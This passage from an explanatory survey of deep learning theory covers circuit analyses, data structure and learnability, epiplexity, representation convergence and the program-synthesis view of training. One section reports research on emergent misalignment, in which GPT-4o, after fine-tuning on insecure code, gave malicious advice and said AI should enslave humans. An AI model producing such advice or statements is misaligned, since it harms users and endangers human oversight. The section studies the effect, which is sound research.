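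A change to training gives stronger evidence, because it needs no copying afterwards. Dai and colleagues added a training term that pulls the entity's representation in a middle layer towards its representation in a later one. Accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% in one Qwen model and from 9.6% to 18.7% in another, and by about a fifth in two Llama models, while recall stayed nearly the same. A fact's location therefore explains part of the failure, but only part, since the models still answered more than 80% of the chained questions wrongly.

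### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning can also generalise much further than intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code without mentioning the security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice or stating that AI should enslave humans. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the training requests gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

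The training examples fit both a narrow solution, such as writing insecure code, and a broad one, such as being harmful in general. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues studied why training normally produces the broad one, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They obtained a narrow solution for comparison by adding a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on other subjects. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a given size of change to the model, and more stable, since random disturbances raised its loss less. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the broad one.

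Varma and colleagues' account of circuit efficiency would predict this kind of preference. A plausible reason is that the narrow solution needs an extra condition, to give harmful answers only if the question is medical, whereas pretraining has already taught the model a general representation of harmful behaviour. In 2025 OpenAI researchers found features in GPT-4o that fit this explanation. Some corresponded to morally dubious characters, and strengthening them increased the misbehaviour while weakening them reduced it.

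The efficiency experiments have two weaknesses as evidence about circuits. They measure the size and robustness of the changes to a model but do not trace how those changes produce harmful answers. They also found the narrow solution by training with an additional penalty, and this method may have missed a more efficient one.

### How much do circuit analyses cover?

A circuit for a task usually accounts for only part of the model's behaviour on it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts the typical share at 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour but cites no study for this figure. A circuit that accounts for a high share may still combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues looked for a single circuit for a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. On a scale where 1 matches the full model, the circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70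 on the box questions. But circuits found on each task alone scored close to zero or below on the other task, so the joint circuit had combined two mechanisms.

A circuit found on one variant of a task may also fail on another variant. Across three models, Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, which differed in wording, complexity or subject. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. The exception was continuing a repeated sequence, the task that induction heads perform, where both circuits worked in all nine pairs.

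In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits recur across examples and whether they are specific to a task. They studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, and selected the most important 10% of components for each example. The results depended on what they counted as a component, and researchers have not agreed on a definition.

| Components | Share of an example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | Specific to the task? |
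|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole layers of units | 88.6% | Hardly |
| Individual units | 3.9% | Yes |

With the larger components, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The choice of method affected which components were in a circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits found by two standard methods for the same task shared 23% of their components, while circuits found by one of those methods for different tasks shared 56%.

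Anthropic's tracing method uses features instead. Researchers train a replacement for the layers of units after attention, built from more interpretable features, then map how these features influence one another on a single prompt. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. Researchers add error nodes, which contain whatever the features miss, to make the map match the original exactly. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, they also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original model, so the map does not explain why the model produced those patterns.

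*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports how much of the computation such maps capture. With the best of the four methods it compares, about 90% of the influence on an average node came from interpretable nodes rather than error nodes. Only 62% of the prompt's influence on the answer followed paths with no error nodes. The second figure is lower because losses accumulate along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step is interpretable, only 59% remains after five steps.

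These percentages apply to tasks and prompts that researchers chose, so they are not estimates for everything a model does. Lindsey and colleagues said in 2025 that their maps gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, published in November 2026, still describes many behaviours as unexplained. It also says that training replacement features for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of GPU hours, and considers the method impractical for the much larger frontier models.

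## What in the data makes it learnable, and why do different networks represent it alike?

A network can generalise only if its data contain a pattern that also holds outside the training set, and random labels contain no such pattern. Any explanation of generalisation must therefore include an assumption about the data.

### No free lunch

Suppose the inputs are the eight possible strings of three binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1, and a learner knows the labels of six of them. The other two could be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last, so its average accuracy is 50%. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, extends this to any number of inputs. Averaged over all possible labellings, every learner has an accuracy of 50% on examples it has not seen.

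Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, reply that this average is irrelevant to real problems because it weights every labelling equally, and almost all labellings are incompressible. At most one string in 512 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Real labels are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used a trained and compressed network to encode the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of the tabular datasets they tried in far fewer bits than a plain list would take, even counting the network itself.

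Goldblum and colleagues also argue that a single bias towards simplicity can serve many unrelated tasks. Convolutional networks are designed for images, in which neighbouring pixels are related. The team trained small ones on tables of data about subjects such as clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The networks still generalised well, and Occam bounds calculated from their compressed size came close to their test error. Language models had a bias towards simplicity even before training. When copies of GPT-2 with random weights generated strings of ten symbols, strings that repeated a short pattern were exponentially more likely than irregular ones.

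However, a short description is not enough to make data learnable. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program that turns a small secret number, the seed, into a long string of digits that nobody without the seed can predict in a practical amount of time. Parity also has a short program but is hard for a transformer that must answer in one pass. So the reply to the no-free-lunch theorem must describe more specifically the structure that networks can use.

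### Parts made of parts

Without special structure in the data, learning from examples becomes infeasible as the number of input dimensions grows. With P examples in d dimensions, the distance between neighbouring examples shrinks only as P^(−1/d). The photographs in ImageNet have an effective dimension of about 50, so halving that distance would take 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many photographs.

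In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) review several kinds of structure that could make data learnable. The answer might change smoothly with the input, but older methods can exploit that too, so it does not explain the advantage of deep networks. The answer might depend on only a few combinations of the input variables, but a network with one hidden layer can find those. It might also be a sum of contributions from small patches of an image, but then distant parts of the image could not affect one another's meaning.

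Cagnetta and colleagues concentrate on hierarchical composition, in which small parts form larger ones over several levels. In a picture, for example, edges can form eyes and a mouth, which form a face. Their artificial task, the Random Hierarchy Model, generates each input from its label. In the simplest version, a label can turn into any of m different pairs of high-level features. Each feature in the pair can turn into any of m pairs of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Pairs that stand for the same feature are synonyms. The network receives only the lowest-level features and has to recover the label.

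Deep networks needed about n_c × m^L examples, where n_c is the number of classes, m is the number of synonyms for each feature and L is the number of levels. The table applies this formula to a task with eight classes, eight synonyms for each feature and eight possible features at each level.

| Levels | Features in each input | Possible inputs | Examples a deep network needs |
|---|---|---|---|
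| 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 512 |
| 3 | 8 | 16.8 million | 4,096 |
| 4 | 16 | 281 trillion | 32,768 |

Each extra level squares the number of possible inputs but multiplies the number of examples needed by only eight. In Cagnetta and colleagues' tests on two-level tasks, networks with one hidden layer needed examples in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

The saving comes from learning synonyms, which are pairs of low-level features that stand for the same thing. Synonyms occur equally often with each label, and these frequencies become measurable with enough examples. A network that treats synonyms alike can replace every pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the input. Repeating this L times leaves only the label. In trained networks, the second layer stopped responding to swaps of synonyms at about the training set size where test error fell. Deep networks whose features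 could not change during training did not get this benefit.

In the version shown in the table, all possible inputs occur, every feature matters, and changing one feature can change the label, so smoothness, low dimension and sparsity can't explain the result. Composition alone can't explain it either. Parity over eight inputs is also a hierarchy of pairs, in which each pair becomes 1 if exactly one of its members is 1. But each pair occurs equally often with both labels, so synonyms can't be identified from these frequencies. Cagnetta and colleagues chose their composition rules at random, which usually leaves a detectable correlation between low-level features and labels.

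Natural images and language are also messier than this model, in which a pair of features can never have two meanings. Simon and colleagues write that no one has yet found a simple way to describe the distributions of real data.

### Power laws

Real data also contains a few very common patterns and a great many rare ones. Suppose the probability of the rth most common pattern is proportional to 1/r². After n examples, a learner that remembers every pattern it encounters will know roughly the √n most common ones. The rest have a combined probability proportional to 1/√n, so four times as much data halves the error.

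Language models improve with data roughly as a power law, and Marcus Hutter showed in 2021 that certain assumptions about the data lead to such curves. This could explain why progress is steady and slow. It doesn't explain generalisation, because the learner in Hutter's example never gets a pattern right if it hasn't seen it before.

### Structure for an observer with limited time

Standard measures of information do not capture how much a network can learn from a dataset. Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity are both very high for random noise, from which there is nothing to learn, and low for the output of a pseudorandom generator, which looks like noise to any practical observer. They are also low for the games of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone, because the rules and the training method have a short description. Yet the trained network holds megabytes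 of useful knowledge about the game.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace these problems to two causes. The standard measures assume unlimited computation, and they don't separate structure from randomness. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is meant to fix both. It starts from a two-part code with a time limit. Let X be the data, treated as a random variable. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for X and generate samples of it within T steps, let P* be the one that minimises

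|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))]

where |P| is the length of the program in bits and E denotes the expected value. The epiplexity is S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program. The time-bounded entropy is H_T(X) = E[log₂(1/P*(X))], the number of bits that remain unpredictable.

For example, suppose there are only three programs that could model a dataset:

| Program | Program length in bits | Bits for the data | Total | Running time |
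|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even guessing | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | Short |
| A catalogue of patterns | 50,000 | 700,000 | 750,000 | Moderate |
| Exact simulation | 1,000 | 600,000 | 601,000 | Very long |

The catalogue is the best choice for an observer with a moderate amount of time, so the epiplexity is 50,000 bits and the entropy is 700,000 bits. An observer with enough time to run the simulation would find only 1,000 bits of structure. The same data can therefore contain more structure for an observer with less time.

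Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues consider only trained neural networks. They roughly estimate epiplexity as the area between the loss curve and its final value, which is the prequential measure of description length. The area is zero on random data, because the loss never falls, and small for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the loss keeps falling for a long time. For each computing budget, they look for the network size and amount of training that give the shortest total code. Requential coding gives a more rigorous estimate, usually several times smaller, but takes 2 to 10 times as long. In their tests, the two methods ranked datasets similarly.

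### Automata, chess, text and images

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all update at every step by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of 64 cells after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens for each of three rules. Rule 15 produces repeating patterns, which the models learned quickly, so epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30 the loss never improved, so entropy was high and there was almost no epiplexity. With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly, and epiplexity was high. The programs that produced the three datasets are almost equally short, so Kolmogorov complexity would hardly distinguish the datasets.

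Rule 54 was also a real example of the simulation in the table. Models that had to predict the final state directly learned more structure as their computing budget grew. Above a certain budget, a model that worked through the intermediate states became the better choice, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly.

Another experiment complicates the idea that prediction leads a network to model what produced its data. The researchers generated sequences of eight symbols from random tables of transition probabilities, and gave the model each table with some of its columns hidden. The generating program only looks up probabilities, but the model learned both to look them up and to estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. Estimated epiplexity was higher when some columns were hidden than when all or none were.

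The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Working out the position from the moves is easy, but the reverse is hard. Models given the position first had a higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, they did about as well as the other models on chess puzzles and significantly better at judging which side was ahead. That fits the theory, but the harder order may also have trained a skill that happens to suit the second task.

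They trained models with up to 160 million parameters on web text, chess games and small images, with a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images contained the most total information but the least structure, since over 99% of their information was random detail in the pixels. Text's high epiplexity may help explain why training on it transfers to so many other tasks. However, the ranking depends partly on the data's format. In estimates for much larger datasets, converting images from pixels into coarser codes significantly raised their epiplexity.

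Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't guarantee success on any particular new task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned, not whether that structure is relevant to the task. In *Compositional Objectives*, Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) show the same limitation in a simplified formula that other researchers derived from epiplexity as a training goal. They construct two representations with identical scores, but one allows perfect classification and the other only guessing.

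### Do networks converge on one representation?

Different networks might represent data in similar ways if the data have a structure that many networks can use. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who know the world only from shadows on a cave wall.

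"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training data and objectives. For each input, it found the other inputs with the most similar activations in each network, then measured the similarity of two networks by the share of these neighbours they had in common. Models that performed well on a wide range of tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did.

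They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models, and more detailed captions increased the similarity. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, which means that the two networks shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours on average. But unrelated networks would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs of images and captions, so the similarity is real.

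Huh and colleagues offer several reasons for convergence:

- **Demanding tasks.** Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so models that train on more varied data have fewer options.
- **Capacity.** If there is a single best representation, larger models are more likely to get close to it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Large networks could represent the same data in many complicated ways, but a preference for simple solutions rules most of them out.

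For an idealised world, they also prove that the optimal solution is unique in one respect. Consider networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. At the optimum, the similarity between the representations of two observations a and b is

log(P(a,b) / (P(a)P(b))) + a constant

where P(a,b) is the probability that they occur together. If bread and butter each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, the logarithm is ln 50, or about 3.9. This number is the same for photographs and for words if each photograph corresponds to exactly one description and vice versa. The result fixes the similarities but not the individual activations, since rotating all the representations together leaves the similarities unchanged.

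The proof does not cover actual models, because real captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, and a photograph cannot show a belief in free speech. Colours come closer to meeting the proof's assumptions. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the same arrangement of colours from which words occur together in text as from which pixels occur together in images, and both arrangements resembled human colour perception.

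### Shared neighbours, different distances

Whether networks converge depends on how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can appear more similar than they are. Some measures give higher scores to unrelated networks when each layer has more units. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. This gives deeper networks more chances of a high score, since two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

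To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted as similarity only the part of a score above what shuffled data typically produce. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ability. For linear CKA (centered kernel alignment), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For scores based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to one another but not on the overall geometry.

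In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this comparison mixes up two differences. Shared neighbours is a local measure and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical values. They added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it links all the inputs into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then calculates what share of the links two networks have in common. This measure also generally rose with model size, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with shared neighbours.

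That correlation is partly built in. The shortest tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are local. The results on distance are more informative. When a mismatch of about 10% in a distance cut a link's weight to roughly a third, the scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. When a 1% mismatch had the same effect, they fell to about 6%. A stricter test inevitably lowers the scores, but the increase with model size also became weaker. So larger models agree more about which inputs belong together, but their agreement about how far apart those inputs are is much weaker.

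### Does the similarity favour one account?

All three accounts can explain why networks would become more alike. If training favours short descriptions of the data, the possible solutions are limited because few short descriptions exist. If good prediction requires tracking the hidden causes of the data, ideal predictors of the same source need equivalent belief states. If a reusable circuit works best with a certain arrangement of features, different networks may learn that arrangement.

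The comparisons cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they don't measure the networks' description lengths or internal computations. Networks with similar representations can also use them in different computations. The "clock" and "pizza" networks of Zhong and colleagues both place numbers on circles, but the researchers concluded that the two networks add those numbers differently. Some of the vision models also pose a problem for the prediction account, because they were trained only to label images, not to predict them.

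Models can also be similar for less interesting reasons. Many share training data and design choices, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may steer their systems towards human-like behaviour. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the similarity depends on the inputs used to compare the models as well as on the models themselves, and that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), similar structures in different models are not enough to show that they represent reality.

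All three accounts need data to contain regularities that very different networks can discover, and this is the premise the evidence best supports. The colour experiment is the clearest example, because the text and the images had little in common except that they came from the same world. The experiment does not show whether the networks found those regularities because they were simple, helped with prediction, or suited a particular circuit.

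## What keeps the three accounts from forming one theory?

Compression, prediction and circuits may be three descriptions of the same process. Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in January, makes the fullest case for this view. Program synthesis means searching for a program that fits given data. Furman hypothesises that training a neural network is in effect such a search, and that it finds simple programs built from reusable parts. If so, a network would predict well because its program behaves like the source of the data. The program would also be a compressed description of the data, and its parts would be the circuits that researchers find inside the network.

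### Networks as program finders

The ideal version of this search is Solomonoff induction. It considers every program that makes predictions, gives each one a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, and predicts with the weighted average. Let p be any predictor that a computer can run, and K(p) the length of its program. The average includes p with a weight of at least 2^(−K(p)), so the probability S(x) that it assigns to a dataset x is at least 2^(−K(p)) times p(x). Taking logarithms gives

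log₂(1/S(x)) ≤ log₂(1/p(x)) + K(p)

If some 1,000-bit program predicts the data well, Solomonoff induction loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program in total, whether the dataset has a million tokens or a trillion. As Furman points out, this guarantee needs no assumption about where the data come from. But no computer can carry out the procedure, and even time-limited versions take exponentially long.

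Furman brings in circuits by defining a program as a solution made of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The network's architecture is like a chip full of general-purpose logic blocks, and training configures the blocks into a particular program.

This would also explain how a network of practical size can represent a solution. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function (the universal approximation theorem), but the number of units needed for an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A full table for a function of 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ rows, while computing the parity of those inputs takes 99 operations on two bits each. If a small logic circuit can compute a function, a reasonably small network can too. Theorists have constructed functions that deep networks can represent with few units but shallow networks only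 with exponentially many. Most of these functions are computed step by step.

Furman acknowledges that the evidence from circuits shows only that networks can learn such programs, not that they usually do. Clean results like the one for modular addition are rare. Furman suggests this may be because researchers are looking at the wrong level. Neuroscientists who studied a games console's processor by disabling one transistor at a time would find no subroutines, although the processor runs programs. The same could be true of neural networks. But looking inside networks can't test the hypothesis if a tidy circuit counts in its favour and a messy network doesn't count against it.

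### Objections from readers

One reader of the essay objected that every network is already a program, and that all networks with the same architecture have the same length, the number of weights times the bits per weight. How well a network does on new inputs depends only on the function it computes, so a complete table of sums modulo 113 generalises exactly as well as a trigonometric circuit that gives the same answers. The essay's claim would then reduce to the more familiar one that networks learn simple functions. Furman replied that gradient descent works on one particular implementation, so two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to further training. Both are right, because how a network implements a function doesn't change its test error but does affect which function training reaches next.

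The same reader asked why architecture and data augmentation matter if networks have a universal preference for short programs. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network, for example, did much better on test images than their plain network, though both fitted the training data perfectly. A possible answer is that program length depends on the programming language. Changing the language adds at most a constant number of bits, but with a small dataset that constant can change which program is shortest.

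Another reader pointed out that networks struggle to find some short programs. If the answer is the parity of k unknown inputs out of n, training takes roughly n^k steps. With 50 inputs, that is 125,000 steps when three of them matter and about 10¹⁷ when ten do. Furman agreed and gave a stronger example, a pseudorandom function, which is a short program whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key. A large enough network could hold the program and the key in its weights, and an ideal learner with unlimited time would find them. Gradient descent can't find them in a practical amount of time, because that would break the cryptography. So it can find only some short programs, and the hypothesis doesn't specify which.

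A researcher who had worked on program synthesis thought networks should be about as modular as evolved organisms, with shared parts but also many odd dependencies, and should find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest. The researcher wondered whether anyone would expect otherwise. To test this view, someone would need to measure the length of a trained network's program.

### Guarantees built from mechanisms

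Some researchers have tried to connect two of the accounts through proofs. A network can be proved accurate by running it on every possible input, which takes 12,769 runs for Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. Someone who understands how the network works may need much less calculation. In the ideal trigonometric formula, the score of an answer c depends only on a + b − c, so checking the formula only requires comparing the right answer with 112 wrong ones.

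In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. They compared 102 ways of proving a minimum accuracy, using networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of it gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure, because a short proof has to assume the worst case for each one and these worst cases add up.

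This is a precise link between circuits and a kind of compression, but the compression shortens the proof rather than the network's description. The researchers could also list every input the proofs cover, so the proofs require no inference from a sample.

Another approach puts features into an Occam bound. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activations from them. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, replaced one layer's activations in a language model with such reconstructions. They also collected a pool G of all the features that appeared in a sample of text. The original model's true loss R(M) then satisfies

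R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

R(G) is the loss when the model can use only features from the pool. ε is the average change in loss caused by the reconstruction, η is the share of new passages that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that such a passage could make. Estimating these quantities from a sample adds terms, including a penalty for the number of possible pools of the same size.

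With 70,000 test passages, the bound for GPT-2 small was 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. For the larger model Gemma-2B, it was 13.60, compared with 17.97. On random tokens, the bound rose above 25 bits per token for both models. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concluded that sparse features, not the number of parameters, determine a model's effective complexity. They also suggested that larger models have more compressible features, because Gemma-2B needed fewer test passages to get a non-vacuous bound.

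*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports numbers that make this interpretation hard to accept. For GPT-2 small, the pool contained all but 66 of the dictionary's 24,576 features. There are exactly as many ways to choose 24,510 features to keep as there are to choose 66 to leave out, so a pool that contains almost the whole dictionary has a small penalty, and one that contains all of it has none. The penalty also doesn't count the weights of the language model or the autoencoder, which hold nearly everything the two have learned.

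The follow-up uses the bound to check whether an autoencoder preserves a model's predictions, and no longer to explain generalisation. With 2,000 test passages, an ordinary test-set bound guaranteed a loss of at most 7.62 bits for GPT-2 small. The bound that goes through the features guaranteed at most 9.18 bits, or 13.96 with the penalty for choosing the pool. This time the larger models needed more test passages, but the setups differed in too many ways to show an effect of size. In Llama-3-8B, reconstructing the activations at layer 4 raised the loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits, so the bound there would stay vacuous with any amount of test data.

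### No known measure of what training minimises

A single theory would need a measure of complexity that training keeps low and that also limits the error on new data. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have described the bias towards simple functions precisely only in very specific settings. The existing measures also give conflicting results. A short program can compute parity, but a one-pass transformer needs large weights to do so, and larger training steps can lower sharpness while increasing the size of the weights.

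Adding a time limit to Kolmogorov complexity, as epiplexity does, makes it more realistic but removes some of the mathematics that makes it useful. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, give the example of symmetry of information:

K(x) + K(y given x) ≈ K(y) + K(x given y)

If the receiver has unlimited time, describing x and then y takes about as many bits as describing y and then x. Suppose x is a pair of random 1,000-bit prime numbers and y is their product. Describing the primes takes about 2,000 bits, and the product then needs no more, because the receiver can multiply them. Describing the product first also takes about 2,000 bits, and a receiver with unlimited time can factor it to recover the primes. But assuming that factoring is hard, a receiver with limited time needs extra bits to recover them, so the total depends on the order.

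One attempt to join the accounts connects compressed activations with compressed weights. Yang and colleagues did this by adding up the same information in two orders and setting the totals equal. That step is valid for Shannon's measure of information, which ignores computing time, but it may not work for an observer or a network with limited time.

### Features and circuits without agreed definitions

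If circuits are short programs, one should be able to measure their length. That requires a rule for what counts as a part. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description, and identify four assumptions behind much of their work:

- Features correspond to directions in a network's activations.
- Features and circuits occupy particular parts of the network.
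- Each feature or circuit matters for only a small share of inputs.
- Complex computations consist of simpler ones.

Nobody has derived these assumptions from how training works, so it is unclear when they hold. The choice of parts can also change the conclusion, as Li and Subramani found when they compared whole attention heads and layers with individual units.

Even when analysts agree on a list of parts, more than one circuit can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a network has to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is 1. One group of units computes "a or b, but not both". Another computes "a and not b, or b and not a". The network adds their scores. Either group still gives all four right answers when the other is removed. An analyst could report the first group, the second, or both together as the circuit. All three reproduce the network's answers, but their descriptions differ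 in length.

Choosing the shortest circuit that works would show one way the network's parts could do the task, but the network may do it differently. The shortest circuit is also hard to find, since a network with 100 parts has about 10³⁰ possible subsets of parts.

### Where does one program end and another begin?

Changing one symbol in a computer program can produce a completely different program, but a neural network's output varies continuously with its weights. Furman describes a path through weight space from a network that clearly runs program A to one that clearly runs program B, which lacks one of A's subroutines. The network's behaviour changes smoothly along this path, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears.

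Suppose a network's output is f(x) + w·g(x), where g is a subroutine. If this output is the best possible prediction and the loss is the squared error, removing the subroutine raises the loss by w² times the average of g(x)². With w = 0.05 and an average of 1, the increase is 0.0025. An analyst who accepts increases of up to 0.01 will conclude that the network doesn't contain the subroutine, while one who accepts only 0.001 will conclude that it does.

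The one special point is w = 0, where the subroutine's 100 weights can take any values without affecting the output, so the network behaves like a smaller one. Furman suggests that such points could provide the missing boundaries between programs. Singular learning theory also studies these points, which lower the LLC. But ordinary training will rarely bring a weight to exactly zero, so anyone who applies the idea to a real network still has to choose a tolerance, and the number of subroutines they count may depend on that choice.

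### Why can gradient descent find short programs at all?

Trying every 100-bit program at a rate of a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years. Whether there is a faster way is a question for meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to work out how complex something is. One of its standard problems is to decide whether any program of at most s bits can output a given string within t steps.

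Goldberg and colleagues explain that if common cryptographic conjectures are true, no efficient method can learn every function that a reasonably small logic circuit computes, including pseudorandom functions. More restricted learning tasks are likelier to have efficient methods. The survey also covers results in which a fast way to distinguish compressible data from random data is enough to build a learning algorithm. Learning therefore doesn't always require finding a short description of the data.

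So the general problem can be hard even though gradient descent succeeds on photographs and text. But the hypothesis that networks find short programs is then incomplete without an explanation of what makes some programs easy to find.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, looked for a training objective that would reward short programs directly. They first showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Extra tokens before the input hold the program, and the transformer's weights carry out its instructions. More layers let the program run for longer, and more tokens allow a longer program. They defined a code in which the transformer's description length is the length of that program plus a constant. As the limits on time and memory increase, the best two-part code of this kind becomes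 at most a constant number of bits longer than any other two-part code, for any dataset. The constant could still be large compared with a real dataset.

Gradient descent can't work directly with such a code, so they built a smooth version, which gives weights a shorter description if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, using longer bit strings as out-of-distribution inputs. For comparison, they started one network from weights that a compiler had written for a short solution.

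| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the model | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The objective worked as intended, since under it the compiled solution was over 3,000 times shorter than the one training found, and only the compiled solution generalised to longer strings. But gradient descent didn't find it. In a simpler network with the same problem, Shaw and colleagues saw the clusters of weight values merge into one, which lengthened the description of the weights. A better optimisation method might avoid this.

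The parity experiment shows that rewarding a short description isn't enough to make training find one. Parity is unusually hard for transformers, however, so the experiment doesn't establish that gradient descent generally misses short solutions. Shaw and colleagues also note that earlier objectives based on description length have not reliably improved generalisation.

Furman speculates that related programs may lie near one another in weight space, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones. Gradient descent could then build a program in stages instead of searching blindly. Research on leap complexity, a measure of how many inputs a network must combine before it makes further progress, supports part of this idea. If each input is +1 or −1, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ alone, though its formula is longer. With the longer function, a network can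 learn that x₁ matters, then x₂, then x₃. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input or pair of inputs gives any information about the output. A program may therefore be easy to find because it has useful intermediate steps, rather than because it has a short description.

### Guarantees that stop at familiar data

The Occam bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the training data, so it can't distinguish between two networks that agree on all of those inputs, even if they disagree completely on others.

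A guarantee can carry over if the new source isn't too different. If no input is more than c times as likely under the new source as under the old one, the error rate can increase by at most a factor of c. If a taxi network failed only in the situations that were rare in training, its error rate would rise from 0.1% in training to 5.4% on the harder test, a factor of 54. There is no such limit if the new source contains inputs that the old one never produces, such as longer strings. The first network in the parity table made no training errors but was wrong almost half the time on longer strings.

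Understanding the mechanism is more useful here than a bound on average error, because a mechanism may give a reason to expect right answers on inputs that never occurred in training. But a reader of Furman's essay pointed out that an ordinary logic circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so covering every length takes a rule for building a circuit of each size. A network trained on strings of up to 20 bits could learn such a rule or something that works only up to 20 bits, and either would give perfect answers in training.

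Features can sometimes reveal that an input is unfamiliar. When Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal gave Gemma-2B random tokens, the penalty for features outside the pool rose from 0.12 to 1.67 bits. But this would miss some failures. For example, if a network classified digits by colour and the link between colour and label were reversed, its features would show nothing unfamiliar.

### A mechanics of learning

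*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, in which Simon and colleagues set out their programme in April 2026, takes a different route towards a unified theory. It starts from the training process instead of from compression, prediction or circuits. They call the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Like mechanics in physics, it would describe how a system moves, in this case how training moves the weights. It would deal mainly in averages over many weights and examples, and make numerical predictions that experiments can test. They give five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging:

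1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly.
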